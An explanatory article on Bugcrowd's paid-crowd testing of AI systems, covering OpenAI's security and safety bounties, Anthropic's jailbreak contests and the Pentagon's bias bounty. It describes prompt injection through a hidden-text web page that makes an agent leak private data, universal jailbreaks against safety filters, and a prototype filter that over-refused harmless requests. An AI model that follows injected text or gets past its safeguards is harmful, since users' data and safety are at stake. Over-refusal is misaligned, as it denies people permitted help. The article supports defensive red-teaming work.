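# Bugcrowd and the use of paid crowds to test AI systems for security flaws, bias and safety risks

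## What is Bugcrowd, and how does crowdsourced security testing work?

Bugcrowd is a San Francisco company that pays independent hackers to find security flaws in other organizations' computer systems. It began in Sydney in 2012. Its best-known product is the bug bounty, a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Bugcrowd runs the platform where customers post these offers and hackers send in their reports, and its staff check the reports for the customers. Since 2023 the company has applied the same approach to AI systems, with OpenAI among its customers.

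Bugcrowd also sells services that work differently. A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel for reporting flaws, usually without payment. A penetration test is a commissioned attack on a system by testers who normally earn a fee whatever they find. Red-teaming is the broader practice of trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its owner can fix the weaknesses.

### From scope to payment

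An online shop that opens a bounty, for example, first defines the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw for which it will accept or pay for reports. It might include its website and phone app but exclude the computers of the firm that processes its card payments, because it cannot authorize attacks on another company's machines. The rules normally include a safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend or take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within the rules.

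The customer also decides how much to pay for each flaw, typically setting a range for each level of seriousness from P1 (most serious) to P5 (least). Bugcrowd publishes a list of flaw types with a default level for each, the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, so that hackers and customers start with roughly the same expectations. Western Union, Bugcrowd's first customer in finance, offered between $100 and $5,000 depending on the flaw. Sophos, a security company, offers up to $80,000.

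A hacker notices that the web address of her order page ends in a number, and that changing the number brings up a stranger's order, including their name and home address. She writes down the steps, attaches a screenshot and submits the report. She does not download thousands of orders to prove the flaw, because that would break the rules and she could lose her safe harbor protection.

Bugcrowd's staff then triage the report. They repeat the hacker's steps to confirm that the flaw is real, search earlier reports to confirm that it is new, check that it is in scope, and rate how serious it is, say P2. The shop makes the final decision. If it accepts the finding, she receives the payment for a P2 and the shop's engineers repair the page. It may instead dispute the rating or say that it cannot reproduce the problem. Such disputes are common enough that Sophos gives them as one reason for using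 an outside platform.

A penetration tester who charges $10,000 for a week's work gets paid even if the shop turns out to be secure. Under a bounty, the shop pays a reward only if somebody finds a flaw, so the hacker bears the risk of wasted effort. Suppose a hacker spends 40 hours on the shop with a one-in-four chance of finding a $2,000 flaw, and half the time somebody else has already reported it. Her expected earnings are only $250, or a little over $6 an hour.

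A sensible hacker looks where flaws can be found quickly. Researchers have found that newer bounty programs attract more hackers than older ones, even where the older ones pay more, presumably because fewer people have already searched the newer targets. Automation also helps. In a report on the state of the business, Bugcrowd credited early adopters of automated reconnaissance and scanning with the rise of "millionaire hunters". But hackers' incentives may not match customers' needs. Sophos warns that its bounty results can lean toward lower-severity issues, which are useful to fix but not always the risks it most wants to eliminate.

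With a bounty program, the customer also gives up a record of what was tested. A competent penetration tester provides one, including the parts where she found nothing wrong. When a bounty program brings in few or no reports, the customer can't tell whether the system is secure or the hackers chose programs that paid more.

Duplicate reports usually earn nothing because the shop pays for new information, and a second report of the order-page flaw contains none. If the shop paid every reporter, a hacker could have ten friends submit her finding too. But under this first-come rule, a hacker can do days of sound work and earn nothing because a rival filed an hour earlier. She can't check beforehand whether a flaw has been reported, because unfixed flaws stay confidential, and she often has to take the platform's word that an earlier report exists.

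Checking the submitted reports is the expensive part of the process. By older estimates, 50 to 70 percent of the reports sent to HackerOne, Bugcrowd's larger rival, were invalid. Language models then made it easy to write plausible reports about flaws that do not exist. Sophos says AI has "dramatically" worsened the already low ratio of valid to invalid reports it receives. It also points to cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended cash rewards in January 2026.

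Better models have not removed the problem, because real flaws also have to be checked. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in important software within six months, and that its people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. In the same week of October 2026, Bugcrowd announced changes to its controls on the accuracy and rate of submissions "to protect triage speed".

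Another remedy is to admit fewer people. Anyone who registers can take part in a public program, while a private program admits only hackers invited by the customer or the platform, usually on the strength of their earlier reports. The customer reads fewer reports and can expect a larger share to be useful, but the hackers testing its systems are fewer and less varied. Some customers start with a private program, fix the easy flaws and then open it to the public, as Western Union did. GitHub, the code-hosting service, now runs one program of each kind. It restructured its bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

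### The company and its owners

Bug bounties are older than Bugcrowd. Netscape ran one for its browser in 1995, and by 2012 several Silicon Valley firms were paying for bugs. Casey Ellis, an Australian who had worked as a penetration tester, saw room for an intermediary that would bring hackers to companies without the staff or reputation to attract them. Bugcrowd dates the idea to a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on September 1, 2012. Ellis founded the company with Chris Raethke and Sergei Belokamen, and its first trial bounty offered a $500 prize pool and a place in a hall of fame. After going through Startmate, an accelerator program for young companies, Ellis moved the business to the United States in 2013, according to Business News Australia's *Sydney-founded cybersecurity group Bugcrowd unites hacker community with Mayhem Security buyout*.

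Venture capital paid for the growth:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1.6 million | Rally Ventures |
| March 2015 | $6 million | Costanoa Ventures |
| April 2016 | $15 million | Blackbird Ventures |
| March 2018 | $26 million | Triangle Peak Partners |
| April 2020 | $30 million | Rally Ventures |
| February 2024 | $102 million | General Catalyst |

First State Super, an Australian pension fund, was one of the investors in the 2018 round. It had once sent the police to the home of a researcher named Webster, who had reported a flaw in its systems, and threatened to sue him. The fund later backed down and thanked him, Fortune (2018) reported. The episode illustrates why hackers want a safe harbor in writing before they start.

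The 2024 round was larger than the previous five combined. Rally and Costanoa also took part, according to the release carried by AAP (2024). Ellis says in his career profile, copied in Stackforce's *Casey Ellis*, that the round valued the company at more than $1 billion. In October 2024, Silicon Valley Bank added a $50 million credit facility, which The Stack says was partly for acquisitions.

Reported figures for the size of the crowd differ. Hackett (2017), in *Top Hackers-For-Hire Startup Names New CEO*, reported 60,000 enrolled researchers in August 2017, while Ellis's profile gives "27,000+" for the same month. For its tenth anniversary, Bugcrowd counted over 275,000 members, about 200,000 flaws and over $80 million in rewards and payments. That is about $290 per member over ten years, so most members must have earned little or nothing. On bounty platforms generally, a small minority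 of hackers submits most of the reports. The number of registered hackers is therefore a poor guide to how many people will examine a given system.

Ellis was chief executive until August 2017, when Ashish Gupta, a former marketing chief at the network company Infoblox, took over. Ellis became chairman and chief technology officer. He told Hackett that the board had not pushed him out and that he preferred engineering and product strategy to finance and personnel.

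Sources give different dates for Gupta's departure, but the company's own announcements place it between August 8 and November 8, 2022. Bugcrowd (2022) announced on August 8 that David Gerry was joining as chief operating officer and would report to Gupta, who was then chief executive. On November 8, Bugcrowd named Gerry chief executive, a position he still holds.

Ellis no longer has an operating role. According to his profile, he became chief strategy officer in November 2023 and an adviser in October 2024, and finished his operational work in January 2026. Bugcrowd's *An Experienced Leadership Team* now lists him as "Founder", with Trey Ford in charge of strategy. Some reference pages still give his older title.

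Bugcrowd still appears to be owned by the same venture investors. Square Peg's *Bugcrowd*, a portfolio page from a firm that first invested in 2013, marks the company "acquired" but gives no buyer or date. This most likely means that Square Peg sold its own stake. Mergr's *Bugcrowd Overview*, an entry in a database of company deals, lists two purchases by Bugcrowd but no sale of Bugcrowd itself. General Catalyst and Rally Ventures were still commenting publicly as backers in November 2025, and the company was still issuing releases as Bugcrowd Inc. in July 2026. Bugcrowd is private and does not have to publish how its shares are divided.

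### Mayhem Security and Savant Pathseeker

In 2022 Bugcrowd called itself the leader in crowdsourced cybersecurity. By July 2026 it had changed the phrase to "preemptive cybersecurity" as it moved into automated testing. In 2024 it bought Informer, a British firm that maps which of a customer's systems face the internet. On November 4, 2025 it bought Mayhem Security, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem* (2025). Mayhem's founders had won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran for self-directed hacking machines. One of them, David Brumley, is now Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer.

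Mayhem's software combines fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to Mergr's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security*. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It is fast but relies on chance. If a program fails only when a certain 32-bit field holds one exact value, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it. Symbolic execution can find that value by treating the input as an unknown, collecting the conditions that lead down each branch of the program, and solving them for an input that reaches the faulty line. It becomes slow on large programs because they have so many branches, so the two techniques work better together than alone.

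Savant Pathseeker, which Bugcrowd (2026) introduced on July 28, 2026, uses language models instead. Its AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, test web applications and the interfaces (APIs) through which programs exchange data. Different agents handle reconnaissance, planning, synthesis and reporting. They run on publicly available models, to which Bugcrowd has added specialized skills written by its own practitioners.

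An ordinary vulnerability scanner compares a system with a library of known patterns and lists possible matches. Pathseeker also attempts the attack, without causing damage, and returns evidence of whether it worked. Guardrails and a manual kill switch are meant to keep it within the customer's scope. Customers can bring in Bugcrowd's human testers on the same platform for anything that needs a closer look. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) describes Pathseeker as a complement to these testers rather than a replacement.

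Bugcrowd claims that Pathseeker can complete in hours what takes people days or weeks, at a fraction of the cost of manual testing, so that customers can test everything they expose to the internet and not only their most valuable systems. The launch material includes no detection rate, false alarm count or results from a named customer. It is also inconsistent about whether the agents can join several small weaknesses into one serious attack. Bugcrowd promises these "chain-attack paths", but says further down the same page that agentic testing is not suited to chaining exploits.

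The company's chief technology officer, Braden Russell, goes further in the release, saying that its hackers find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), errors in business logic and broken access controls "that automation and AI simply can't find". The order-page flaw in the imaginary shop is a broken access control. The claim about zero-days is very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 29,000 candidates, even though most of those still await review and reading source code differs from probing a live website. Bugcrowd's *Deeper than a scanner. Broader than a pentest* says more cautiously that the abilities are "still developing". It also acknowledges that auditors may not accept agentic testing alone for some requirements, such as those of the payment card industry.

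Hackers have their own stake in how Pathseeker develops, because their past reports record in detail how people find flaws, and a model trained on those reports could compete with them. Bugcrowd says it does not use hackers' reports or customers' data to train or fine-tune Pathseeker's models. For later versions, it promises to work with its Hacker Advisory Board on a way to recognize and reward researchers' contributions, but it has not yet given the terms.

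At launch, only customers in an early access program could use Pathseeker. A general release was planned for later in 2026, but there was still no sign of it in early December.

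## What do Bugcrowd's AI programs pay people to find?

OpenAI opened a security bounty on Bugcrowd on April 11, 2023. OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and had Bugcrowd manage submissions and payments. The bounty covered the software around the model, including ChatGPT and OpenAI's API.

OpenAI's bug bounty program did not cover the content of the model's responses. OpenAI paid nothing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce what its developer has trained it to refuse, unless they also caused a security problem that OpenAI could verify. According to the program's rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, this was because safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers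 could use the reports to improve the model.

This reason has some merit. In the imaginary shop whose order page showed strangers' orders, an engineer can fix the flaw by adding the missing check. But if OpenAI trains a model to refuse one reported jailbreak, a reworded version may still work, and OpenAI could end up paying for hundreds of variations on a weakness it already knows about. The reason doesn't apply to every AI flaw, though. Bugcrowd lists changes to access rules among the possible fixes, alongside retraining. If an assistant can be tricked into emailing out private files, its maker can stop it from sending email without the user's approval.

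The rules also forbade researchers from publishing what they reported. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted". She argued that the best researchers won't accept secrecy in return for pay they may never get, and that the public should know about dangerous flaws a company chooses not to fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's bug bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026, or about 12 a month. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) had announced a fivefold increase in the top reward, to $100,000.

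OpenAI raised its other rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base limit for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses for well-written reports and loyalty to the program can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI pays more for a reliable demonstration of a flaw because it helps engineers isolate and fix the bug.

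Outside hackers now compete for these flaws with OpenAI's engineers, who use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. OpenAI is also bringing in researchers from Cathedral, a security company, to attack its systems with the same models.

### The safety bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program on Bugcrowd. It covers three areas of harmful behavior and misuse, and reports don't have to involve a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026).

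The largest category covers agents that browse, run code or act in a user's accounts. The main target is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes third-party text for an instruction and follows it. A report qualifies if the attacker's text makes someone else's agent do harm or leak sensitive information at least half the time. OpenAI will also consider other harmful actions by its agents, including those involving MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data), if the harm is plausible and material.

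Another area is OpenAI's proprietary information, including what its models reveal about their reasoning. The last is the integrity of accounts and the platform, such as ways to get around a ban or the controls against automated use. Both areas relate somewhat to safety. For example, a banned user may have been banned for something dangerous. But finding these problems also protects OpenAI's business, and a leaked trade secret may not harm any user.

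The rewards are much lower than for security flaws. OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for reducing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion. A hacker who can look for either kind of flaw therefore has a strong financial reason to work on the security bounty.

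OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage the reports themselves and can move a report from one program to the other. Bugcrowd hosts the program, but OpenAI decides whether its own product's behavior counts as harmful. A researcher who thinks OpenAI defines harm too narrowly has little recourse, particularly when the definition depends on OpenAI's own policies.

The program keeps the reasoning of 2023. A report must still describe a problem that OpenAI can fix through a clear set of steps, and requests for "general product improvements" earn nothing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. But OpenAI now accepts that some AI behavior can meet this test. Agents account for much of the change, because hijacking an agent involves an attacker, a victim and an action that engineers can block.

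Three invented reports show where the lines fall:

- **Another user's chats.** A researcher finds that changing an identifier in a request to ChatGPT's servers returns a conversation from another account. She confirms it with two accounts of her own. This goes to the security bounty. The model did nothing wrong, and the flaw would be just as serious in an email service.
- **A web page that hijacks an agent.** She builds a page containing hidden text. When an agent visits it on behalf of a test account, the agent sends the account's private data to her in 14 of 20 attempts. At 70 percent, this clears the threshold for the safety bounty. At 6 of 20 it would not, although a real attacker would be happy with that rate.
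- **A rude chatbot.** She finds a prompt that makes ChatGPT swear at her. Neither program pays. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak that is out of scope, along with answers that anyone could easily find with a search engine.

A jailbreak that produced useful instructions for a biological weapon would be far more serious, but the public safety bounty might not reward her for that either. OpenAI runs private campaigns for such work. One, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), took applications from August 25 to September 15, 2025, and admitted only vetted people. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first team to do so with several prompts would receive $10,000. Participants had to keep everything secret, including their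 prompts and the model's answers. The announcement does not name Bugcrowd as the host.

In this program, OpenAI was willing to pay for a jailbreak because it had set a precise task with a clear test of success. A successful prompt might not lead to a simple fix, but it would show that the safeguards could fail completely. The secrecy is also easier to defend than in the security bounty, since publishing a working prompt could help someone misuse the model before OpenAI had a fix.

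OpenAI does not appear to have published results from the public safety bounty. The November increases applied to the security program.

### How AI flaws entered the taxonomy

Bugcrowd had to decide how to rank AI flaws before most of its customers had any experience with them. It added the first entries for language models in version 1.12 of its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (VRT), dated December 18, 2023 in the changelog. The entries drew on a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. In ITPro's *Inside Bugcrowd's plans to “demystify” AI security with new vulnerability reporting scheme*, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, said the possible scope was so vast that people had trouble knowing where to start.

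Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* gives the highest default priority, P1, to three of the new entries: prompt injection, output handling and training data poisoning. Output handling covers cases where a second program uses a model's output without checking it, which lets an attacker use the model to insert malicious code into, say, a web page. Training data poisoning means feeding a model material that corrupts what it learns. A fourth entry, "excessive agency", defaults to P2 and applies when a model has more permissions or autonomy than its makers intended. Bugcrowd also extended an existing entry to cover prompts that crash an application or make it unusable for others, with a priority that varies by case.

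The list in version 1.12 was short. For example, it had no entry for model extraction, which means copying a model by studying its answers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a paper from September 2025, counts model extraction among AI attacks.

Bugcrowd also used "prompt injection" more broadly than OpenAI does. Its definition includes role-play jailbreaks, in which the user is trying to get around the safeguards and there may be no victim. Read literally, the taxonomy gave a rude chatbot the same default priority as a hijacked agent, while OpenAI would pay up to $7,500 for the hijacked agent and nothing for the rude chatbot. Customers can set a different priority, but the default is too coarse to help much in ranking these findings. The changelog shows no revision of these entries up to March 2025.

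Version 1.14, released on July 9, 2024, added eight types of bias. Bugcrowd defines them roughly as follows:

| Category | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Representation bias | The training data omits or underrepresents a group the model should serve |
| Data | Pre-existing bias | The training data contains historical or social prejudice |
| Algorithmic | Processing bias | The way an algorithm processes data leads to biased decisions |
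| Algorithmic | Aggregation bias | The model systematically favors some demographic groups when processing their data |
| Societal | Confirmation bias | The algorithm selects information that fits existing beliefs and disregards the rest |
| Societal | Systemic bias | The model consistently favors some groups, for structural or historical reasons among others |
| Misinterpretation | Context ignorance | The model decides without considering the wider context |
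| Developer | Implicit bias | Developers' own biases enter the model, usually through the training data |

All eight have a default priority of "varies", so hackers can use the taxonomy to classify a finding but not to estimate what it is worth.

The names are also hard to apply, because most of the definitions describe a cause and an outside tester normally sees only the model's answers. If a hiring assistant keeps ranking women below equally qualified men, the training data may contain too few women (representation bias), or it may accurately record decades of prejudiced hiring (pre-existing bias). Several other types would fit as well. The tester can show the unequal treatment, but she would need access to the data to tell which type it is.

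### Why severity is harder to rate

The taxonomy can be quite exact about conventional flaws. In the order page example, if a hacker who changes an easily guessed number can view sensitive records but not edit them, the default rating is P3. If she can edit them but not view them, it is P2, and if she can do both, it is P1. If the identifiers are too complex to guess, the rating is only P4, even when she can do both. A triager can settle the rating by trying the attack, and will usually get the same result each time.

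Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. An injected web page that hijacks an agent 40 percent of the time falls below OpenAI's threshold, but if a triager tries it ten times, there is a 37 percent chance that it will work at least five times and appear to qualify. An attack that works 60 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of appearing not to qualify. With 100 attempts, both errors fall below 3 percent, but somebody has to run 100 attempts for every report, and the developer may update the model in the meantime.

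The threshold is a sensible way to keep triage manageable, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try many times. An injected page that works once in 100 visits would still compromise about 1,000 agents if 100,000 visited it. Some ordinary software bugs are also intermittent, and security teams don't usually dismiss them just because most attempts to exploit them fail.

Severity also depends on the product that uses the model. Microsoft's (2023) AI bounty rules excluded manipulated responses that only the attacker sees, and rated manipulated responses as more severe if they reached other users or affected decisions about those users. The same false sentence might be harmless in a private chat and very costly in a program that approves insurance claims. A list of flaw types therefore can't show how severe a flaw is unless it also describes the product.

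A tester who reports bias also has to show that the result isn't due to chance. Suppose she submits 100 loan applications to a model under names common in one ethnic group, and the same 100 under names common in another. The model rejects three from the first set and eight from the second. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and a single rejected application is even weaker evidence. She needs more trials, and then somebody has to decide how large a difference is serious. Engineers cannot decide that alone, because it depends on the law and on what the customer considers fair.

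### Bias assessments and penetration tests

Bugcrowd began selling an AI Bias Assessment on April 16, 2024, after helping to run the Pentagon's first AI bias bounty. It is a private, timed contest. According to Bugcrowd's data sheet, *AI Bias Assessment*, the customer decides the length, scope and scoring with Bugcrowd's advice, and Bugcrowd then selects people skilled at writing prompts that expose bias. Bugcrowd's staff check and rank the findings, the customer approves them, and participants are paid according to the severity of what they found.

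Customers thus get examples of bias but no estimate of how often it occurs, because participants earn money by finding the worst cases and have no reason to record the ordinary ones. A bank could learn that its loan assistant can treat two applicants unfairly without learning whether this happens once in ten applications or once in ten thousand.

Bugcrowd (2024) says that security scanners and penetration tests can't detect such bias. That is true of ordinary ones, which were never designed to. It would be more useful to compare crowd testing with the work of researchers who run thousands of matched prompts automatically, but Bugcrowd's launch material doesn't do this. The material includes an endorsement from the founder of ConductorAI, Bugcrowd's partner in the Pentagon contest, but no bias findings from a customer.

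The release does give figures for security flaws across the platform as a whole. According to the release, finding almost 23,000 high-impact vulnerabilities in 2023 helped prevent "up to $100 billion" in potential breach costs. That is about $4.3 million per flaw, close to IBM's estimate of $4.45 million for the average data breach that year. Bugcrowd cites IBM's work and appears to have assumed that each flaw would otherwise have led to a separate breach.

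Part of Bugcrowd's sales pitch is also out of date. The company told federal agencies that a White House memorandum of March 2024 required them to detect data bias, but the Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025.

Bugcrowd's penetration tests of language-model applications are closer to its older business. Testers examine the whole application, including the data the model can read and the tools it can use. For a shop's customer-service chatbot, they might check whether one customer can obtain another's address, or whether text in an uploaded document can trigger a refund. They use the OWASP list as a shared set of weaknesses to check. As with other penetration tests, the shop should get a record of what they tried. There appear to be no published detection rates for these tests or for the bias service.

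### HackerOne and Anthropic

HackerOne also hosts security and AI safety bounties. In October 2025, HackerOne reported that programs on its platform had paid out $81 million in a single year, about as much as Bugcrowd reported for its first decade. It hosted Twitter's algorithmic bias contest in 2021, three years before the Pentagon's.

In August 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered up to $15,000 on HackerOne for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. Participants needed an invitation and tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a new round.

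| Program | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Maximum | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (Bugcrowd) | The public | Security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | OpenAI, with Bugcrowd managing submissions |
| OpenAI safety bounty (Bugcrowd) | The public | Reproducible harm or abuse with a clear fix | $7,500 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI GPT-5 biology campaign (host not named) | Vetted applicants | A jailbreak that answers ten set questions | $25,000 | OpenAI |
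| Anthropic jailbreak bounties (HackerOne) | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas | $15,000, later $25,000 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's biology campaign has more in common with Anthropic's bounties on HackerOne than with OpenAI's own public programs on Bugcrowd. The choice of platform seems to matter less than what the developer wants to know. Developers can also use more than one platform. In its post on the first language-model entries, Bugcrowd names Anthropic among the AI companies it has worked with, though it doesn't describe the work.

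In an early Anthropic contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by prototype filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, which makes the result less impressive, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Anthropic revised the filters and opened a public test in February 2025. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

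Anthropic knew roughly how many people had tried, for how long and at what task, so their failure was evidence about the prototype. The owner of an ordinary bounty that brings in no reports lacks this information. Anthropic's evidence was still limited, as the public test soon showed for the revised version. OpenAI's figure of 409 rewarded security flaws doesn't provide a comparable measure of effort or indicate how many flaws remain.

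## What did the Pentagon's AI bias bounty do, and what did it find?

In early 2024 the US Department of Defense held a bias bounty, a prize contest for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly. Members of the public questioned a chatbot about imaginary military tasks, and Bugcrowd and a partner company judged their reports. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the results, so the main evidence of the contest's findings is a blog post by the winner.

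### Twitter's contest

Twitter held the first known bias bounty in 2021, on HackerOne. The company used a model to crop photo previews by predicting where people would look first. Users complained in 2020 that it favored white faces over Black ones, and Twitter studied the problem and retired part of the tool. Twitter (2021) then released the model and its cropping code to the public and gave contestants one week to submit evidence of harms that the company's own researchers had missed.

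The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500 and totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021). Contestants found that the model also disadvantaged elderly people, disabled people and Arabic text, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). One winner used emoji to show that the model favored lighter skin.

Four judges gave each entry points for the type of harm, then multiplied those points by other factors, including how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes this system and the criticism it drew. Much of the criticism came from Kenway, François and colleagues in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, a 2022 report for the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies and campaigns against harms from AI. They objected that scoring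 by the number of people affected steers hunters away from harms to small groups. If a model demeans women and trans people equally badly, the harm to women scores higher because there are more women, so a contestant with only a week has good reason to look for harms to women first.

Twitter could count the people affected after paying for the discovery, when deciding what to repair. Counting them is sensible then, because a company that can't fix everything may want to start with the most widespread harm. A company is also most likely to notice large groups' problems by itself, because those groups send more complaints and make up more of its data.

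### How the Pentagon's contest worked

Bugcrowd had worked for the Pentagon since 2018, when it won a contract under the bug bounty program Hack the Pentagon. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* also lists HackerOne and Synack as contractors for the program. In December 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced a one-year bounty with Bugcrowd covering some public websites, open at first only to invited researchers (*Continuous Bounty*, 2023).

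The CDAO opened the bias bounty on January 29, 2024. It planned two such exercises, with ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI as partners, according to its release in MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* gives the official closing date as February 27 but notes that the event's website listed March 11.

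Participants typed prompts into a chat page connected to an open-source language model. They could see its answers but got no special access to its inner workings. Each prompt had to describe a "conceivable but notional" military use. For example, a participant might give the chatbot a roster of five soldiers and ask which three to send for officer training. Participants could report an answer if it favored or disadvantaged a protected class, a group that US law shields from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age or pregnancy. Bugcrowd's staff tried to reproduce each reported answer and gave it a priority, and ConductorAI scored it against a rubric.

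The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round, with prizes of $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000. The other qualifiers got $250 each. If all 35 places were filled, the prizes would total $24,000, the amount the Pentagon had set aside. Five findings for $250 is $50 each, a quarter of what OpenAI's security bounty offered for a minor flaw in 2023.

The Pentagon said that participants needed no coding experience. But the qualifying round was a race, which favors people who already know how to write a report that triagers will accept. A race also rewards people for reporting the biases that are quickest to find. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, was a security professional at GitHub.

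The judges had to apply an awkward definition of bias. The bounty brief, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, first defined bias in legal terms, as output with a "disproportionate impact" on a protected class, and then described AI bias as the presence of "prejudice or unfair inaccuracies". A chatbot that assumes every nurse is a woman shows prejudice, even if nobody loses anything by it. Disproportionate impact, as with the loan applications under different names, shows up only over many decisions, so a participant who submits one conversation can demonstrate prejudice much more easily than impact.

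### What the winner found

Hoodlet described the contest under his blogging name, securingdev, in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. He submitted 150 findings but doesn't say how many the judges accepted. He writes that the model "absolutely discriminated against pregnant women" and tended to treat superior officers as men, often answering "yes, sir!" It gave human resources work to women and software work to men. When he asked which companies' proposals should go forward and included details of their chief executives, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names.

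In another test, Hoodlet asked the model to choose people for a medical research project and explicitly told it to pick a diverse group. It still tended to choose young men. The test shows that one instruction failed on one model, which is too little evidence for his conclusion that hidden instructions can't remove bias from a model and that the only remedy is to curate its training data. An organization could also remove names and sex from the files before the model reads them, although other clues might remain, or not let a chatbot choose people at all.

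The people and tasks in these tests were imaginary, and the contest did not test a system that the Pentagon was using to make such choices. The findings therefore show what could go wrong if the military used this model in these ways, but not how often a real military system treats people unfairly.

Hoodlet also found the judging frustrating. He says the organizers had no taxonomy for scoring findings and no clear guidelines for deciding whether an answer was biased. Bugcrowd says its work for the Pentagon included documenting how to classify and rank bias flaws. Both accounts could be true if Bugcrowd worked out the categories as the reports came in. It added bias to its public taxonomy that July.

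Triagers rejected some of Hoodlet's early findings because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely". In one case, it had described women as likely to be caretakers in the home. The hedging was a poor reason for rejection, since stereotypes are often claims about what is likely. Other findings passed the reproduction stage, but Hoodlet then heard, without explanation, that the client did not consider them biased.

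Bugcrowd rated about a dozen of his findings P3, but ConductorAI gave them scores equivalent to P2. When he asked Bugcrowd to correct the priority, the findings ended up as "Not Applicable". He believes they would probably have earned him points if he had said nothing.

Hoodlet had a financial interest in these decisions, and the judges' side of the disputes isn't public. But he won, so it is hard to attribute his complaints to losing. He also credits the organizers with trying something new and says their meeting afterward was cordial. He advised them to communicate more openly and to announce when they had seen enough of one type of finding. In his endorsement of Bugcrowd, ConductorAI's founder called the partnership "highly successful" but didn't say how many findings were valid.

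### Consistency and bias

Hoodlet recorded his tests to show that his results were reproducible. He says he could make the model choose the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and that random choices would produce this result less than 0.06 percent of the time.

The true figure is far smaller. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so if the model picks at random, each of the nine choices after the first has a one-in-ten chance of matching it. The chance that all nine match is 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion.

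The correction makes little difference to the argument, because a model can be consistent without being biased. If three of the candidates have the best records, a fair model should choose them every time. A language model can also be set to give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, whether or not the answer reflects bias.

A better test changes only the protected trait. Suppose the model picks an imaginary Captain Ruiz in all ten runs. The tester adds to Ruiz's file that she is pregnant, changes nothing else on the roster and runs the prompt ten more times. If the model now never picks Ruiz, the new line is the cause. But language models sometimes change their answers after trivial edits, so the tester should also try a line saying that Ruiz plays tennis. If the model stops picking her then too, the problem may have nothing to do with pregnancy.

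She then needs more rosters, because ten identical runs of one roster count as little more than one observation. Say she tests one randomly chosen woman on each of 100 rosters, and adding the pregnancy changes the outcome for 20 of the women. If pregnancy made no difference, about as many women should gain a place as lose one. A split of 18 losses to 2 gains, or worse, would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries.

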